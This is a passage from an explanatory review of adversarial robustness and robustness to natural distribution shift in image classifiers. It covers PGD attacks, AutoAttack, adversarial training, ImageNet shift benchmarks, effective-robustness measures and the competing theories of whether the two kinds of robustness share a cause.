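# Adversarial robustness and robustness to natural distribution shift: the evidence that they come apart

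## What the two kinds of robustness are and how they are measured

In machine learning, robustness is a model's ability to stay accurate on inputs that differ from its training data. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, and it has developed as two fairly separate literatures. One studies adversarial robustness, which is resistance to inputs that someone has deliberately altered to make the classifier fail. The other studies robustness to natural distribution shift, which is a difference between training and test data that arises in real, unmodified inputs. For example, a tumour detector trained only on slides from one group of hospitals faces such a shift when it receives slides from another hospital with a different staining protocol.

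The two kinds of robustness might be expected to go together, since both failures seem to show that the classifier relies on the wrong features of the image. Testing this requires a score for each kind, and the scores must be comparable between models that differ in baseline accuracy. Making them comparable is the harder part.

### Attacks and their budgets

An adversarial example is an input altered on purpose, usually by a very small amount, so that a model gets it wrong. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) defines the term formally for a picture $x$ that the model correctly classifies as $c$. A second picture $z$ is an adversarial example for $x$ if it lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, is still a valid image, and gets some label other than $c$. The limit $\epsilon$ is the attacker's budget. Without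 it, the definition would include a picture of a dog with a cat pasted over it, which the model should label differently. With a small enough budget, the true label cannot change, so any change in the prediction is a mistake.

Researchers mostly measure the distance with one of two norms. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, so a budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An attacker with an L2 budget can spread the change thinly or concentrate it. In CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny pictures with 3,072 colour values each, an L2 budget of 0.5 (on a scale where each value runs from 0 to 1) allows a change of about 2.3 steps in every value, or of 127 steps in just one.

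The usual way to search for the most damaging change within the budget is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) built its account of robustness around this method.

1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the model's loss (its penalty for being wrong) with respect to the pixel values. This gives the direction in which to nudge each value so that the loss goes up.
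3. Take a small step that way. Under an L-infinity budget only the sign of the gradient counts, so every value moves up or down by the same amount $\alpha$.
4. If the result has left the permitted region, move it back to the nearest point inside. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2, often for dozens of rounds.

In symbols, with $\theta$ for the model's parameters, $y$ for the correct label and $\Pi$ for the projection,

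$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right).$$

The procedure is called "descent" even though it climbs the loss, because climbing the loss is the same as descending its negative. An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of this kind, using the full budget.

PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst picture in the region, because the loss has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues checked how much this matters by restarting the attack from 100,000 random points around each of five pictures. The peaks were far apart but had very similar heights, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. The similar heights are decent evidence for this in the networks they examined, but they acknowledged that an isolated higher peak could still exist.

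### Training against attacks

The same paper turned the attack into a recipe for training. Ordinary training looks for parameters that make the average loss small. Adversarial training looks for parameters that make the loss small after an attacker has done its worst:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\right].$$

Here $D$ is the distribution the training pictures come from, $\delta$ is the change to the picture, and $S$ is the set of changes the budget allows. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum trains the model against it. In practice, training runs PGD on each picture and then updates the model on the altered picture with its correct label. In 2017 this produced a CIFAR-10 model that kept 46% accuracy against the strongest attacks its makers tried, and a model for handwritten digits that kept more than 89%. Both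 needed considerably larger networks than ordinary classification does.

Adversarial training enlarges the set of pictures the model must handle, but only by $S$, a small region around each training example. The formula still averages over the original distribution $D$. A new camera, a drawing or an unfamiliar background changes $D$, and will usually move a picture far outside a budget of 8/255. The formula therefore gives no guarantee under natural shift, and any benefit there would have to come indirectly, through the features that the training leads the network to use.

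### Why one attack is not enough

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally it would be the share that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change, but computing that exactly is intractable in general, and NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. In *RobustBench*, the paper behind a public leaderboard of robust models, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) therefore treat every reported figure as an upper bound, because a weak attack may miss changes that would cause errors and so overstate the model's robustness.

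Much of the early literature on defences made this mistake. Croce and Hein attributed part of the problem to PGD's fixed step size and part to its usual objective, the cross-entropy loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the correct class. As that probability approaches 1, the gradient of the loss shrinks, and at ordinary computer precision it becomes exactly zero, leaving PGD with no direction to follow. Multiplying all of a model's raw class scores by a large constant can cause this without making the model any more robust, because the top probability goes to almost 1 while every decision stays the same. Croce and Hein found that nearly every entry of the gradient was zero in a published CIFAR-10 defence. Dividing the scores by a constant before attacking was enough to get a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

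AutoAttack is a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning by the user. Two are versions of PGD that automatically reduce their step size when progress stalls. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the model's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest change that flips the label. The fourth, Square Attack, only queries the model's outputs, so vanishing gradients don't affect it. RobustBench runs the four in sequence, each on the pictures that the earlier attacks failed on, and counts a picture as robust only if none of them makes the model misclassify it.

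Croce and Hein then re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, AutoAttack produced a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. A single run of PGD is therefore no longer enough evidence that a defence works. AutoAttack is only a minimum test, and RobustBench still invites attacks designed for the specific model being tested.

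The correction affects how to read the comparisons with natural shift, several of which predate it. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) compared 204 models using plain PGD with 100 steps and L-infinity budgets of 0.5/255 and 2/255. The accuracies it reports under attack are therefore upper bounds. Its budgets are also smaller than later became usual; RobustBench uses 4/255 for the same kind of image. The overestimate is probably limited for adversarially trained models, since Croce and Hein describe adversarial training as one of the few defences that stronger attacks had not defeated. It could be larger for other defences.

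### Natural and synthetic shifts

Taori and colleagues distinguish natural from synthetic shifts by whether anyone has modified the images. A natural shift uses only unmodified images, while a synthetic shift comes from altering existing ones, for instance by adding noise, blur or simulated fog. Under this definition, adversarial examples are also a kind of synthetic shift.

Corruption robustness is a model's average accuracy under random, non-adversarial damage such as noise or compression. Robust accuracy measures the worst case, because the attacker searches for the one change that this particular model handles badly.

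Nearly all the test sets accompany ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes whose standard test, according to *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024), contains 50,000 images. (ImageNet's own name for these is the validation set, but researchers use them as the test set.) The ones that recur are these:

- ImageNet-C applies noise, blur, simulated weather and digital damage such as JPEG compression to the standard test pictures, at five levels of severity. Counts of its corruptions vary: *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) gives 15 and the 2024 paper 19. It is the one synthetic set on this list.
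- ImageNetV2 is a fresh set of 10,000 photographs that Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, gathered by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could.
- ObjectNet consists of objects that paid crowd workers photographed with a mobile app, against varied backgrounds and from varied angles. *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022) counts 18,574 images in the 113 classes it shares with ImageNet.
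- ImageNet-R holds 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 classes, such as paintings, embroidery, toys and tattoos. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020), in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, collected them mainly from the photo-sharing site Flickr.
- ImageNet-Sketch, from Wang, Ge and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power*, contains sketch-like images and matches the standard test in classes and scale.
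- ImageNet-A holds 7,500 photographs on which a particular network failed.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust are groups of neighbouring video frames that look alike to people.

ImageNetV2 is the mildest of the natural shifts. Recht and colleagues used the same source as the original ImageNet, photographs from a similar period and the same labelling instructions, yet accuracy still fell by 11 to 14 points. The newest models lost the least accuracy and the ranking of models hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that a decade of tuning had fitted models to the particular pictures in the old test. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder, and showed that they could recover the old scores almost exactly by keeping only the easiest candidates. Part of the drop may come from how they selected the pictures. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues cite an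 estimate that correcting for statistical biases in the selection would shrink it to 3.6%. Taori and colleagues cite an experiment in which people did about equally well on the old and new sets, so the new photographs are not simply unreadable.

ObjectNet's reported drop is much bigger, about 40 to 45%, and more contested. Borji, in *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), objected that many of its scenes contain several objects, when the classifier should be given only the one it is meant to identify. Taori and colleagues note that a substantial drop remained after Borji accounted for such problems.

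The video test sets are the closest in form to an attack. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, chose one "anchor" frame from each of 3,139 videos, took up to ten frames on either side (about 0.3 seconds), and had four people discard any that looked different from the anchor or had the wrong label. A group of frames counts as correct only if the model classifies every remaining frame correctly. Shankar and colleagues point out that this score would be exactly robust accuracy if the group contained every image within an Lp budget of the anchor instead of the neighbouring frames. However, the frames come from real videos, and nobody computed them to make a model fail.

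### Natural adversarial examples are not attacks

ImageNet-A contains only unaltered photographs, so it does not test adversarial robustness. A reader could easily think it does, because Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) called the photographs "natural adversarial examples" in the paper of that title.

Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes from Flickr, the wildlife site iNaturalist and the search engine DuckDuckGo, and ran them through versions of ResNet-50, a widely used network. They discarded every photograph the network classified correctly, and every one where it gave the correct class more than 15% confidence. They then limited how often the same misclassification could appear, and picked clear, single-object pictures by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads fell to 8,925 after the network's filter, 1,452 after the limit on repeated misclassifications,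 and 80 after the final selection. They estimated human accuracy on the final dataset at about 90%, while DenseNet-121, a network not used in the filtering, was about 2% accurate.

In ImageNet-A, "adversarial" describes how the photographs were selected. An attacker starts with an image that a particular model classifies correctly and computes a change, within a budget, that makes the model misclassify it. ImageNet-A consists of unmodified photographs, so no budget applies, and the set stays the same for every model tested. It therefore belongs with the natural distribution shifts, though it is an unusually hard one.

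The selection of images also affects the scores. Taori and colleagues found that models less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary ImageNet perform close to chance on ImageNet-A, whereas among more accurate models, each extra point on ImageNet comes with at least eight points on ImageNet-A. The slope changes sharply at the accuracy of ResNet-50, the network used to filter the images. A large gain on ImageNet-A may therefore be weaker evidence of robustness than it seems.

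### Separating robustness from accuracy

Taori and colleagues argue that raw accuracy on a shifted test is a bad measure of robustness because standard accuracy is a confounder that raises the shifted score even when the model is no more robust. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while a second scores 90% and 76%. The second model does better on the shifted test, but its accuracy drops by 14 points between the two tests, compared with 5 for the first.

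The size of the drop is also an imperfect measure of robustness, because more accurate models generally have smaller drops. In the ImageNetV2 experiment, AlexNet, a landmark network from 2012, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, a loss of 12.5 points, while the best model then available fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, a loss of 10.7. A model's shifted score therefore needs to be compared with the score that an ordinary model of the same standard accuracy would get on the same shifted data.

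Such a baseline is possible because the two accuracies have a nearly linear relationship. For ImageNetV2, Recht and colleagues summarised it as new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) later documented near-linear trends across many more models and shifts, including satellite images from later years and wildlife photographs from new camera sites. On ImageNetV2, a straight line accounted for 99.6% of the variation among 219 models after the axes were rescaled. Changing a network's size, its training time or the amount of training data from the same source tended to change both accuracies while keeping the network on the line.

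The linear trend has exceptions. Models with 95% accuracy on slides of breast-cancer tissue from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% (chance level) to 95% on slides from an unseen hospital. The trend also failed for some synthetic corruptions, including Gaussian noise. A baseline fitted to a linear trend means little where the trend doesn't hold.

The rescaling deals with a technical nuisance. Accuracy cannot go below 0% or above 100%, but a straight line can, and the formula for ImageNetV2 predicts negative accuracy for any model below about 18%. A point of accuracy is also worth more near the top: going from 95% to 96% removes a fifth of the errors, going from 50% to 51% only a fiftieth. Taori and colleagues therefore convert each accuracy $p$ to its logit, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which runs from minus to plus infinity. (Miller and colleagues use the probit, a close relative.)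 They take only standard models, those with no robustness intervention and no training data beyond ImageNet's own, and fit

$$\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_2) = a\,\mathrm{logit}(\mathrm{acc}_1) + b,$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the standard test and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one. If the shifted set covers only some of the ImageNet classes, the standard test uses the same classes. Converting the line back into percentages gives a function $\beta$, the expected shifted accuracy for any standard accuracy. The effective robustness of a model $f$ is its distance above or below that expectation:

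$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)).$$

A $\rho$ of zero means that the model loses as much accuracy under the shift as ordinary models of similar accuracy do, not that it withstands the shift.

Effective robustness alone would reward an intervention that ruined a model, so long as the ruin was slightly less than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues therefore pair it with relative robustness, which compares the altered model $f'$ with the same model $f$ before the intervention:

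$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f).$$

They ask a useful intervention to make both positive.

An example shows how much the two can differ. The invented line $\mathrm{logit}(y) = 0.95\,\mathrm{logit}(x) - 0.5$ predicts accuracy under distribution shift, $y$, from standard accuracy, $x$. A standard model has 76.1% standard accuracy (logit 1.158), so the line predicts 64.6% under shift (logit 0.600). Adversarial training lowers the model's standard accuracy to 62.4% (logit 0.507), for which the line predicts 49.5% (logit −0.019). Suppose the standard model scores exactly what the line predicts and the adversarially trained one scores 50.0%.

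| Model | Standard accuracy | Predicted on shifted test | Actual on shifted test | $\rho$ | $\tau$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 0 | (baseline) |
| Adversarially trained | 62.4% | 49.5% | 50.0% | +0.5 | −14.6 |

The line and the shifted scores are made up, but the two standard accuracies are those of a ResNet-50 and an adversarially trained version of it in the comparison by Taori and colleagues, to one decimal place.

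Someone who looked only at $\rho$ would report that adversarial training had helped a little, and someone who looked only at $\tau$ would report a disaster. The definitions themselves reconcile the two, since

$$\tau(f') = \left[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))\right] + \rho(f') - \rho(f).$$

The bracket is the change predicted by the loss of standard accuracy alone, here 49.5 − 64.6 = −15.1 points. Adding the half point of effective robustness gives −14.6. $\tau$ is the measure that matters when choosing a model to deploy, and the standard model is much better by that measure. $\rho$ is more informative about whether resistance to attack carries over to natural shift, because it removes the effect of the standard accuracy lost through adversarial training.

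However, a $\rho$ of half a point is weak evidence. On a test of 10,000 pictures, sampling error alone can be up to about one point either way. $\rho$ also depends on the choice of line. The real ImageNetV2 formula predicts 49.1% for a model at 62.4%, which would raise the same model's $\rho$ from 0.5 to 0.9. Critics have questioned the baseline itself too, so the measure is most persuasive when many models depart from the line in the same direction by several points.

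## The case that the two share a cause and improve together

Researchers give several reasons to expect adversarial robustness and robustness to distribution shift to improve together. Some treat a shift as an attack spread over a whole dataset. Others argue that adversarial examples follow from the ordinary mistakes classifiers make on noisy images, or attribute both kinds of failure to the features classifiers learn. If correct, some of these arguments would explain much more than others.

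### A shift as many small changes

Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021) give the most formal version of this argument in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training* ("OOD" means out-of-distribution). They measure the size of a shift by the Wasserstein distance, which pairs every picture from the training distribution $P_0$ with one from the shifted distribution $P$ so that the pairs are as close together as possible. $W_\infty$ is the largest gap within any pair, and $W_2$ is the root-mean-square gap. The distributions within distance $r$ of $P_0$ form a "ball" around it.

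Write $f(x)$ for the model's expected loss on picture $x$. The argument then runs as follows.

1. Let an attacker move every picture to the worst point within $r$ of it. The altered pictures form a new distribution, which lies in the ball because no picture has moved further than $r$. The worst distribution in the ball is therefore at least as bad as the attack.
2. Now take any distribution in the ball. Each of its pictures has a partner in $P_0$ at most $r$ away, so the attacker could have reached it from that partner. No distribution in the ball is worse than the attack.
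3. The two quantities are therefore equal:

$$\sup_{W_\infty(P_0,P)\le r} \mathbb{E}_{P}[f(x)] = \mathbb{E}_{P_0}\left[\sup_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le r} f(x+\delta)\right].$$

4. If attacks of size $r$ raise the average loss by at most $\epsilon$, the model's risk (its average loss) on every distribution in the ball is at most its ordinary risk plus $\epsilon$.

Adversarial training aims to minimise the right-hand side of the equation. Mehrabi, Javanmard and colleagues (2021), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Distributionally Adversarial Training*, note the same correspondence, using a distance that is infinite between examples with different labels. The correspondence therefore covers shifts in the images but not in what the labels mean.

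Under $W_2$, a few pictures may move a long way as long as the average movement is small. Yi and colleagues bound the effect of these pictures with Markov's inequality. At most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the pictures can move further than $r/\epsilon$, so if the loss never exceeds $M$, they add at most $M\epsilon$ to the risk. But the model must then withstand much larger attacks, of size $2r/\epsilon$.

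A real model sees only $n$ training pictures, so the full theorem for $W_\infty$ needs robustness to attacks of size $2r$ on those pictures (a new picture may lie $r$ from a training picture, and the shift may move it by another $r$). With probability at least $1-\theta$, the gap between the worst shifted risk and the training risk is then at most

$$\epsilon + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d_0)^{2D/r^2+1}\log 2 + 2\log(1/\theta)}{n}},$$

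where $d_0$ is the number of colour values in a picture and $D$ the largest L1 distance (the sum of absolute differences) between two pictures. The bound doesn't grow with the size of the network, which Yi and colleagues count as an advantage over earlier ones. But the second term is astronomical. For CIFAR-10 pictures, with $r$ = 8/255 and a modest $D$ of 1,000, it only falls below $M$ once $n$ exceeds roughly 6,144 to the power of two million. The theorem gives no usable number for any actual dataset, and the persuasive part is the equality in step 3.

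The equality is exact, so the argument depends on the premise that real shifts are small in this distance. Yi and colleagues accept that their bounds become vacuous for large shifts, and they exclude ImageNet-R because most pixels differ between a photograph and a cartoon. Many other shifts probably have to be excluded too. For a shift to have a $W_\infty$ of 8/255, every new picture must have a counterpart in the original distribution that differs by at most 8 steps in every colour value. The counterpart needn't show the same object, but ObjectNet was built to collect pictures like a chair lying upside down on a bathroom floor, and such a picture is unlikely to have one.

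Their image experiments test robustness to synthetic corruptions, using ImageNet-C and CIFAR-10-C. They trained a ResNet-34 with small perturbation budgets (on CIFAR-10, 2/12 in L2 or 2/255 in L-infinity). The CIFAR-10-C figures are for the highest corruption severity, and the ImageNet-C figures average all five severity levels.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
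| Standard | 94.8% | 57.8% | 74.0% | 15.0% |
| Adversarial, L2 | 94.9% | 71.0% | 73.7% | 36.3% |
| Adversarial, L-infinity | 93.5% | 73.8% | 68.4% | 33.4% |

The ImageNet-C gain is doubtful because the standard model's 15.0% accuracy looks too low. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, measured 38.8% for an ordinary Inception v3, a different network with similar accuracy on clean pictures. Neither adversarially trained model exceeds that figure.

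The CIFAR-10 gain is more believable, but uneven. L-infinity training raised accuracy under Gaussian noise from 34.8% to 80.2%, but lowered it under fog from 67.0% to 41.0% and under reduced contrast from 36.8% to 16.1%. Yi and colleagues suspect that fog and contrast changes shrink the pixel values, which makes a fixed perturbation relatively larger, and they recommend a smaller perturbation budget for these cases. More generally, as they increased the budget, accuracy on corrupted images rose and then fell. They attribute the fall to the loss of clean accuracy.

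The theorem can't fully explain the gains either. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by about 5.5 in L2 distance, which is about 33 times the perturbation budget used in training, so the model improved on images far outside the region that training covered.

The language experiments are closer to the question because they test models on real texts from another source, which is a natural shift. Yi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a pre-trained language model, while perturbing its word embeddings (the vectors that stand for words), because words themselves can't be changed by tiny amounts. In sentiment classification, L2 adversarial training on short expert film reviews raised accuracy on long amateur ones from 90.1% to 91.5%, and the reverse transfer improved from 87.0% to 88.5%. L-infinity training raised accuracy on letters from 82.5% to 84.1% for a model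 trained on telephone transcripts to judge whether one sentence follows from another. On a sentence-similarity task, correlation rose from 62.1 to 67.7 in one transfer between news sources but fell slightly in a transfer between two kinds of caption. Most of the gains are one or two points and the results have no error bars, but they are in the direction expected if the two kinds of robustness improve together.

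Yi and colleagues also speculate that ordinary pre-training on enough data makes language models robust to small input changes, and that this robustness is why they perform well on text from new sources. They found that small attacks disturbed BERT's internal representations less than those of a randomly initialised copy. RoBERTa, which had more pre-training than BERT, was disturbed even less. This fits the theory, but more pre-training could also improve both kinds of robustness without one causing the other.

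### Attacks as a consequence of errors in noise

Ford and colleagues start from the fact that ordinary classifiers make some mistakes on pictures with random noise. Suppose the boundary between the right and wrong answers is flat and lies at distance $d$ from a clean picture. Add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every colour value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters, and it is a single Gaussian variable with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many pixels there are. The noisy picture crosses the boundary when this part exceeds $d$. With $\Phi$ for the cumulative normal distribution, the error rate is $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, and so

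$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

With an error rate of 1% and $\sigma$ = 0.1, the boundary is 0.23 away, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.326. The noise has a typical length of $\sigma\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is now the number of colour values. For a 224 by 224 colour picture, $n$ is 150,528 and the length is 38.8, so the nearest error is about 167 times closer than a typical noisy picture. The noise changes colour values by around 25 of their 255 steps, whereas an attack spread evenly over the picture needs to change them by only about 0.15 of a step. A model can therefore be right on 99% of very noisy pictures and still fail on an invisible change, even if its decision boundary has no unusual kinks.

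The formula links the two kinds of error, since fewer mistakes in noise mean a more distant boundary. But the distance grows very slowly:

| Error rate in noise, $\sigma$ = 0.1 | Distance to nearest error | Noise length divided by that distance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 | 303 |
| 1% | 0.23 | 167 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 | 126 |
| 0.0001% | 0.48 | 82 |

Even with an error rate of one in a million, the decision boundary still lies within an L2 budget of 0.5. The calculation that links attacks to average error therefore also explains how a model with a very low average error rate can remain easy to attack.

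Real networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues tested how closely the formula fits them. For each test picture, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with PGD. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the formula's prediction, in both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models. The adversarially trained model departed from the formula most, with errors further away than predicted. For individual pictures, the nearest error can also be much closer than the formula predicts. For one photograph of a panda, the rate at which noise changed the model's label to "miniature poodle" implied an error at distance 0.246. An attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189, but an attack that could target any wrong class succeeded at 0.024.

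Part of the conclusion holds even if the boundary isn't flat. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, if any model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the noisy copies of a picture, at least half of those copies lie within $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. For a given $\mu$, a flat boundary keeps errors as far away as possible. *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018) had proved a bound of this type for a simple artificial dataset. The inequality applies to attacks on noisy pictures, not on the clean original, and it gives only an upper limit on the distance to an error. Resisting attacks on noisy pictures therefore requires making few errors in noise, but making few errors in noise doesn't guarantee that resistance, because the remaining errors may still be very close by.

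Ford and colleagues concluded that adversarial and corruption robustness should improve "hand in hand". On CIFAR-10-C, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%, and training on mild Gaussian noise raised it to 81.2%. Consistent with this argument, several published defences that had merely disabled gradient attacks did not improve accuracy in noise. But adversarial training cut accuracy from 85.7% to 55.3% on the most severe contrast corruption, and an adversarially trained model for handwritten digits scored 78.2% in Gaussian noise, against 96.9% for an ordinary one. Ford and colleagues attribute the digit result to the model's ability to remove small changes by thresholding the pixels, which breaks the assumption that the decision boundary is nearly flat.

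The link depends on errors on noisy inputs, not on test errors in general. Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, studied an artificial visual task with practically unlimited training data. The remaining test errors lay near the true boundary between classes, on pictures that people also find hard, but attacks succeeded almost everywhere. Restricting attacks to pictures that the task could produce removed 90% of the adversarial errors, and training with Gaussian noise had a similar effect. Improving accuracy on natural inputs alone may therefore not remove the errors that attackers find just outside the natural distribution.

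### Predictive but fragile features

The broadest argument concerns what classifiers learn. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns a picture into a number. With labels $y$ of +1 or −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label, and robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst permitted change:

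$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] \ge \rho > 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}\left[\inf_{\delta\in\Delta} y f(x+\delta)\right] \ge \gamma > 0.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the set of changes the attacker may make. Standard training rewards the use of any useful feature, including fragile ones whose correlation with the label an attacker can reverse. Adversarial training penalises reliance on these fragile features.

To show that such features exist, Ilyas and colleagues trained a network on almost nothing else. They took, for example, a picture of a dog, picked the class "cat" at random, and altered the picture slightly until an ordinary network classified it as a cat. They labelled the result "cat", although it still looked like a dog, and did the same for the whole training set. A new network trained on these pictures scored 63.3% on the ordinary CIFAR-10 test, where guessing gives 10%, and 87.9% on Restricted ImageNet,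 which has fewer and broader classes. In a second version, the wrong label always depended on the true one, so learning from the visible objects would have produced systematically wrong answers. A network trained on this version still scored 43.7% and 64.4% on the same tests. The alterations must have added patterns that help to identify cats in ordinary photographs.

A companion experiment has replicated less well. Ilyas and colleagues rebuilt the training images to keep mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses, and found that standard training on them produced a fairly robust model. In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated this on CIFAR-10. Their model's robust accuracy was only 2.0% at a perturbation budget of 8/255, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that the rebuilt images still contained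 fragile features.

Work on simplicity bias, the tendency of networks to learn the simplest predictive feature and neglect the others, connects adversarial robustness to robustness under natural shift. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) proves that a network trained on an artificial dataset with two perfectly predictive coordinates relies exclusively on the simpler one. A single straight cut can separate the classes along that coordinate, while the other coordinate needs several cuts. The network therefore fails if an attacker perturbs the simple coordinate, and also if that coordinate stops predicting the label in new data. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (2023) describes this bias as a proposed key reason for both weaknesses.

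The weak point of this argument is the word "fragile", because a feature can survive one kind of change and fail under another. Green grass is a useful sign of a cow, and it easily survives a change of 8/255 in every pixel, so we wouldn't expect adversarial training to discourage its use. But it fails when the cow is on a beach. Conversely, a faint texture that an attacker can erase may be just as reliable in photographs from a new camera. The argument holds only if the features that fail under attack are largely the same as those that fail under natural shift. The opposing case uses a linear model to explore what happens when they aren't.

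Recent work has made a single cause look less likely. Crawford and colleagues compared each attacked network with four others that differed only in their random starting point. Some attacks changed the predictions of the whole group, suggesting that they used features of the data. Others exploited flaws specific to one network, and these were especially common among weak attacks. Adversarial training protected against both, so some of its benefit may come from removing network-specific flaws that have little to do with natural shift.

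Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, propose that superposition is a major cause of adversarial vulnerability, perhaps the primary one. In superposition, a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with one another. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, show in artificial settings that superposition is enough to create vulnerability, but they present this as a complement to explanations based on the data. An attack that exploits this interference could succeed even if every stored feature remained reliable in new photographs. More directly, *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that, in CLIP models, out-of-distribution classification and adversarial robustness benefit from different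 degrees of simplicity bias.

### What the arguments predict

The predictions differ most for natural shifts, which is where the later experiments are most informative.

| Argument | Adversarially trained models on shifted data | Corruption-trained models under attack | Models that resist natural shift, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Wasserstein shifts | Smaller drops when pictures change little; no prediction for distant shifts | No prediction | Harder to attack, if the speculation about pre-training is right |
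| Errors in noise | Gains in noise and similar corruptions | Modest gains, mainly after training on noise | Little gain unless errors in noise almost vanish |
| Fragile features | Gains on most natural shifts | Gains where corruptions disturb the same features | Harder to attack |

The Wasserstein argument limits the drop in performance between ordinary and shifted data, so it gives reason to expect positive effective robustness, $\rho$. Relative robustness, $\tau$, could still be negative if adversarial training lowers standard accuracy too much. Neighbouring video frames are the natural shift most likely to meet the argument's premise, and a failure on sketches would not count against it. The fragile-features argument is not limited to certain shifts in this way. If adversarially trained models stay on the trend line for ordinary models when tested on new photographs, or if models far above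 that line are as easy to attack as others, then the features that attacks exploit are mostly not the ones that natural shifts disturb.

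## The case that the two are separate or in conflict

Researchers who doubt that the two kinds of robustness share a cause make two claims. The first is that they are separate, so training for one has little effect on the other. The second is that they conflict, because adversarial training can make a model rely more on features that merely accompany a class, such as the background. Adversarially trained models should have an effective robustness of about zero on new photographs if the two are separate, and below zero if they conflict, at least where the new photographs break the link between class and background.

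### Nearby pictures and new pictures

In 2020, Taori and colleagues argued that synthetic and natural robustness are separate, after finding little or no transfer from the first to the second in most of their comparisons. They point out that researchers define synthetic shifts exactly, as operations on pixels. A natural shift can change the lighting, the composition of the scene and the type of object at once. Nobody can list all the possible changes to an image, and those within an Lp budget are only a tiny part of them.

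It is easy to underestimate how small an Lp budget is. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, note that a small Lp distance makes two pictures look similar, but that two pictures can also look similar when the distance is large. If a picture moves sideways by one pixel, every pixel along a sharp edge takes its neighbour's value, which can change it by 200 steps out of 255. Rowe, Thérien and colleagues (2022), in *A Closer Look at Robustness to L-infinity and Spatial Perturbations and their Composition*, rotated, scaled and shifted every picture in the CIFAR-10 test set, and none of the altered copies fell within the Lp budgets they considered.

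Rowe and colleagues also trained networks against each kind of change. Their pixel attack had an L-infinity budget of about 8/255. Their spatial attack tried 300 combinations of rotation (up to 30 degrees) and shift (up to 3 pixels) and kept the worst. The CIFAR-10 accuracies were:

| Training | Unaltered pictures | Pixel attack | Spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94% | 0% | 26% |
| Against pixel attacks | 85% | 53% | 19% |
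| Against spatial attacks | 95% | 0% | 82% |
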